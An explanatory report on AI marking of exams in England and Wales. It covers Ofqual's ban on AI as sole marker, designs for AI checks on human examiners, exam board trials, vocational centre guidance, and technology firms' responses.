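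The accountability argument is that a grade affects a student's future, so a person should be answerable for it, and a computer program cannot be. One objection is that the awarding organisation already answers to Ofqual for every mark and would continue to do so if AI did the marking. *Using AI with confidence*, City & Guilds' guidance for centres, likewise tells assessors that they remain fully accountable when they use AI tools. Formal responsibility is therefore easy to assign, but it is harder to make meaningful if nobody at the awarding organisation has read the essay and another company controls the model.

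Bauckham worries that students could not properly challenge a mark from an AI system. This seems solvable for a single script, since an examiner could mark it afresh, much as in a review today. The examiner should probably not see the AI's mark first. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark. When the mark was too harsh, the error remaining after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger if they thought the mark came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. They corrected overly generous marks equally well in both cases.

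The consequences for other students are more difficult. If a review finds that an examiner has made a serious mistake, the board can check that examiner's other work. If an LLM has made one and nobody can explain it, every answer the LLM marked is in doubt, and Ofqual asks whether people would have to re-mark them all. If the board did find the cause, it could re-mark only the affected answers, but it would then have judged those students' work in a different way from everyone else's.

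University appeals raise a related problem. The body that handles students' complaints in England and Wales cannot overrule a university's academic judgement, but Wonkhe points out that this protection applies only if an expert has formed a view. Whether a person or an AI decided a mark is a question of fact, which a student can dispute. Exam boards have a different appeals system, but they too would have to show how they reached a result.

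### What students have agreed to

Bauckham describes GCSEs and A levels as an implied social contract in which students take standardised tests on the promise that employers and universities will value the results. Students also expect trained examiners to mark their work. He concludes that a "technically perfect" marking system could still fail if people did not understand it or know who was responsible for its mistakes.

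Greater accuracy alone cannot secure public consent to AI marking. But consent can change, and students expect human examiners partly because the current rules require them. The need for consent is a strong argument against introducing AI marking halfway through a course, but a weaker one against announcing the change years ahead, publishing the evidence and starting with students who have not yet chosen their subjects. Ofqual accepts that public confidence would not necessarily suffer, and in 2024 it planned research into what students, parents and teachers think.

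AI marking could also harm schools, and a better model might make the harm worse. Teachers who work as examiners take what they learn about assessment back to their classrooms. With a better model, boards would need fewer examiners, so fewer teachers would bring this knowledge back, and fewer people could step in if the system failed during the summer's marking. Boards could still train teachers in assessment, but Ofqual doubts that the money and enthusiasm would last once boards no longer needed teachers to mark.

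## AI in support of human markers, and how awarding bodies and technology firms responded

The two uses of AI that Ofqual calls promising are checking human marking and training new markers. Its working paper also mentions software that picks out unusual answers. Examiners would still mark every script, so these uses could improve marking without making it much cheaper.

### How an AI check on an examiner works

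One design comes from a 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues, which Ofqual summarises in the working paper. An examiner and a model mark the same answer separately, and the software compares their marks. If the marks differ by more than a limit set in advance, the answer goes to another examiner.

Suppose a question is worth eight marks and the examiner's and model's marks may differ by up to two. The examiner gives one answer 5 and the model gives it 6, so the examiner's mark stands. The examiner gives the next answer 2, but the model gives it 7. A senior examiner reads it, preferably without seeing either mark, and finds that the student finished the answer on an extra page that the examiner missed. The board corrects the mark and checks the examiner's other work for the same mistake. If the senior examiner had agreed with the 2, the mark would have stood, and the board would have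 learned something about the model's weaknesses.

A check like this should be good at catching missed pages, mistyped marks and examiners who become harsher as they tire. Seeding can also expose a tired examiner, but only if a seed comes up at the right time, whereas the model marks every answer. The check fails when the model makes the same mistake as the examiner. If both are too generous to a fluent essay with a weak argument, their marks agree and nobody looks at the essay again. The check also misses errors smaller than the limit, which can matter to a student who is one mark below a grade boundary.

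Most of the answers that the software flags may have the right mark. Suppose examiners seriously mismark 2,000 answers out of 100,000. The software flags 1,400 of those, but also 4% of the 98,000 correctly marked answers, which is another 3,920. Senior examiners then have 5,320 answers to reread, and only about a quarter of them need a new mark. This still finds far more errors than checking at random, since a random sample of the same size would contain only about 106 of them.

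The rereading is in addition to the ordinary marking, so a board that added an AI check would need as many examiners as before. The board might save some time by using fewer seeds, or if better marking led fewer schools to ask for reviews. But the biggest saving would come from dropping the first human marking, which the rule prevents.

Ofqual expects "no efficiency gain" from having the model mark first and an examiner review every mark. It also warns of anchoring, the tendency of examiners to stay close to a mark they have already seen. When the examiner and the model mark in parallel, the examiner decides on a mark before seeing the model's.

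A board needs less evidence to use a model as a check than to let it mark alone, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a senior examiner's time, while a wrong mark could lower a student's grade. Bias can still affect the results. If a model undermarks essays written in a dialect, the software will flag more of them, and a reviewer who sees the model's low mark may give a lower mark because of it. Ofqual wants boards to keep monitoring whether the discrepancies affect some groups of students more than others.

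The working paper also describes averaging the examiner's mark with the model's. If an examiner gives an essay 12 and the model gives it 16, the student gets 14, a mark that no person chose. The model is not the sole marker, but it affects every student's result. It is hard to see how its half of the mark could meet the requirement for human judgement.

### Unusual answers, training and the innovation service

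Software can look for unusual answers without marking them. It could identify students who wrote in the wrong answer space, or who took an approach that the mark scheme did not foresee, and send their work straight to a senior examiner.

A related technique, similarity-based marking, uses software to find answers that closely match one an examiner has already marked. Ofqual reports that this has been very successful where marks depend on specific concepts. A board could also use it to check marking by finding nearly identical answers that received different marks. Copying the old mark to the new answer is riskier. This is little more than applying an answer key if the two answers are word for word the same, but a neural network that matches them by meaning is interpreting the new answer.

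Ofqual gives less detail about training, but it suggests that a large gap between an examiner's mark and the model's could mean the examiner needs more standardisation. A board could then give the examiner practice on the kind of answer that produced the gap.

Awarding organisations can ask Ofqual's innovation service how the rules apply to new ideas. The service is meant for well-developed proposals, including AI tools that an organisation has already tried out and wants a view on before using them more widely. Staff also identify the regulatory risks. Ofqual describes the service as support and does not mention exemptions, so an awarding organisation could not use it to get permission for AI-only marking.

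### What the exam boards have tried

AQA, which sets and marks more than half of all GCSEs and A levels, has said the most in public about AI marking. Although it is a charity, it would benefit from anything that made examiners easier to recruit or their marking more reliable.

AQA (2023) told the government that it had tested ChatGPT and two other models on publicly available science papers and found them too inaccurate for high-stakes exams, though it saw a use for AI in checking marks. That November its chief executive, Colin Hughes, said AQA could use machines to check human markers' work "pretty much tomorrow morning", Schools Week reported. He said public confidence was the only obstacle, and compared the technology to driverless cars, which people distrust even though, in his view, they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

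AQA's own research suggests there were also technical obstacles. Tes (2024) reported that AI marks matched senior examiners' marks on 80% of shorter answers, including GCSE biology questions worth three or four marks, but on only 65% of answers worth six marks. Sending every mismatch to a senior examiner would have meant rereading about a fifth of the short answers and a third of the longer ones. AQA planned to repeat the exercise on data from that summer's exams, without changing any student's mark. When asked whether it was ethical to leave marks unchanged if the AI revealed a problem, AQA said it did not yet know whether the method was robust.

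This is a reasonable answer for an experiment, but it will be harder to give once the method has been shown to work. A board with good evidence that a mark is wrong can hardly ignore that evidence just because it came from a trial.

AQA's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, a submission to the House of Commons Education Committee, describes plans to test the AI method in summer 2026 on a small sample of live GCSE questions and A level data. AQA aimed to find marking anomalies "in real time" and send any significant ones to a senior examiner. The submission was written before the trial, so it contains no results.

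The submission gives the same figure as in 2024, a match with senior examiners of up to 80% on shorter questions, although models have improved a great deal since then. The figure may come from the same research. It is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary examiners match senior examiners on the same questions. If they match 95% of the time, the model is a weak check, but if they match only 80% of the time, it is about as good as a second examiner.

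AQA also complains that many AI companies rely on benchmarks written by non-specialists and use selective evidence for their products. It wants transparent, standardised tests, comparable to those used to evaluate human performance, and backs the government's plan for national benchmarks. Such benchmarks would help exam boards compare products and would presumably apply to AQA's own AI tools.

Neither OCR nor Pearson appears to have published results from a comparable trial. OCR's parent organisation, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, held discussions on the subject and summarised them in *AI and Assessment*. Participants saw significant opportunities but worried about preserving human judgement, and many warned against letting the technology's strengths and limits dictate the purpose of assessments. Pearson was due to give evidence to MPs alongside AQA on 8 September 2026, according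 to the Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026).

Researchers at the University of Cambridge, not its exam board, tested AI on students' long answers to open-ended questions. ai@cam, Cambridge's AI programme, reports that the AI chose the same degree band as human markers only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. Degree work is very different from a GCSE answer, and the mock exam study by Fox and colleagues had much better results with essays. Still, a board that had tested its AI check only on short science answers would have little reason to trust it with A level history.

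### Guidance for colleges and training providers

Vocational awarding organisations have a more immediate problem, because centres mark much of the work and any tutor could use a chatbot to do it. Within weeks of Ofqual's letter, Gateway Qualifications published a notice extending the ban to centres, including for assessments that centres write themselves.

City & Guilds and NCFE, another large provider of vocational qualifications, put more emphasis on what centres may do. Their almost identical guides, both called *Using AI with confidence*, support using AI in marking and feedback as long as a person reviews all the work. Both organisations sell qualifications to colleges and training providers, so they have a commercial reason to help with marking workloads, but also a strong interest in complying with Ofqual's rules.

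City & Guilds requires assessors to read every submission in full and to check the AI's output for mistakes, bias and departures from the assessment criteria. The centre has to train its assessors, audit the AI's output regularly and tell staff what to do when they disagree with it. It must also tell learners and their carers how it uses AI, and let learners complain if they think they have been treated unfairly. During external quality checks, the centre has to tell City & Guilds about its use of AI. NCFE sets the same requirements.

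A centre may not use a learner's original work to train an AI model without permission from the learner and their carer, unless a copyright exception applies. It also needs the awarding organisation's consent before entering the organisation's intellectual property, presumably including mark schemes, into an AI model. A tutor could therefore break the rules unintentionally by pasting a City & Guilds mark scheme into a public chatbot without that consent, even if the chatbot is never used for marking.

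City & Guilds admits that reading everything in full may reduce the time saved. Most of the remaining saving probably comes from drafting feedback, which can take longer than deciding on a mark. The guides do not require assessors to decide on a mark before seeing the AI's, which leaves assessors open to the anchoring that Ofqual warns about. A centre could add this requirement with little extra effort, since assessors have to read the work anyway.

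### The position in Wales

The Welsh regulator, Qualifications Wales, has reached much the same view. Its *Our updated position statement on artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 14 August, notes Ofqual's clarification that AI may not be a sole marker and warns that using AI "to fulfil the role of an Assessor" is currently likely to break the Welsh conditions too. This is less definite than Ofqual's "does not comply", but awarding bodies in Wales have a legal duty to meet the conditions, so few would want to rely on the difference.

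The similarity matters because some awarding organisations work in both countries. WJEC, for example, is based in Cardiff and offers GCSEs in England under the name Eduqas. If Wales had allowed AI-only marking, these organisations would have needed a different marking process in each country.

Qualifications Wales is also talking to software developers about whether their tools could be predictable, dependable and explainable enough to benefit learners. In research it published in April 2025, people with an interest in qualifications thought AI could make assessment more efficient but stressed that humans should check its judgements.

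### What technology firms want

Technology firms have mostly welcomed Ofqual's approach while pressing for more freedom to use AI. The e-Assessment Association responded to the July 2026 revision by calling for a move "from policy to practice". It accepts that human oversight is fundamental, but wants regulation to evolve with the evidence and not block progress. Its members include technology providers as well as awarding organisations, so many of them would gain from wider use of AI.

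The association's main evidence is the 91% agreement figure from the project that referred low-confidence answers to people. The figure comes from an entry to the association's own awards. The association does not name the project or the qualification, explain the method, or say whether "agreement" means exactly the same mark or one within a few marks.

It is also unclear whether the 91% includes the answers that went to people. Suppose a system marks 100,000 answers and refers the 20,000 that are hardest for it to mark. If the 91% covers only the other 80,000, the AI would probably have done worse on the full set, and about 7,200 answers would have marks that differ from the benchmark and that no one had reviewed. The figure shows that such systems can perform well in some settings, but an exam board could not use it to decide whether one would work for GCSE English.

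RM has a direct commercial interest because it is adding AI marking to a platform that awarding organisations buy. It says it will use AI alongside human involvement and comply with local regulations. It also reports that some countries, which it does not name, want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow. If they do, their live exams could provide Ofqual with evidence that nobody can currently collect in England.

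At its spring 2025 conference, RM presented trials of AI marking in two kinds of English language test, one for schools and one for people learning English as a foreign language. RM concluded that AI marking was "as effective as human marking". Language tests are among the easiest tests in which to show this because they repeat similar tasks. RM also hoped to sell the service it was testing. In *AI marking that works with you*, RM invites awarding bodies to join further trials in return for early access to the technology.

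Another part of the company sells software for comparative judgement. Experts repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and the software turns their decisions into a ranking. RM Compare's *Beyond the Black Box* calls Ofqual's principles a "gift" to innovation. It proposes that AI should mark most of the answers while experts rank a sample, so that a board can see where the two disagree. This could be a good way to test an AI marker. But if the AI's marks counted for students outside the sample, the proposal would seem to break Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker.

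Ravindran, co-founder of the AI assessment company sAInaptic, is more cautious about designs of this kind. In *AI in Assessment*, she calls Ofqual's emphasis on human judgement a safeguard rather than a constraint. She warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of an automated process can create "a false sense of assurance", and wants designers to decide in advance when a case goes to a person and which prevails when the person and the AI disagree. Her company would benefit if buyers saw careful design as the main thing to pay for, but her warning matches Ofqual's own concern about uncritical review.

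No exam board or technology firm appears to have publicly asked Ofqual to drop the rule. This is only weak evidence that they support it, because neither group has much to gain from opposing it publicly. Exam boards depend on Ofqual for their recognition, and technology firms want those boards as customers. A firm that dislikes the rule can also sell its AI as a checking tool in England and as a marker elsewhere.

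### Teachers and students

There is little direct evidence of what teachers think. Tom Richmond, founder of the education think tank EDSK, told Tes in 2024 that he did not think teachers or school leaders wanted to remove humans from exam marking altogether. But he saw "enormous potential" for AI, because exam boards struggle to recruit enough markers and people want marking to be more reliable. The teachers' union NASUWT was also due to give evidence at the September 2026 hearing. Its members could have mixed interests, since AI might reduce their school marking but also the paid examining some of them do in the summer.

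University students seem more hostile, and according to Wonkhe they tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should be able to use AI in marking. Ofqual's rule does not cover them, and their answers might depend on whether they imagine a chatbot replacing the lecturer or providing a second check on the lecturer's mark. A GCSE student who already uses AI to mark practice essays might feel differently, especially if the alternative is a single examiner whose mark nobody checks.
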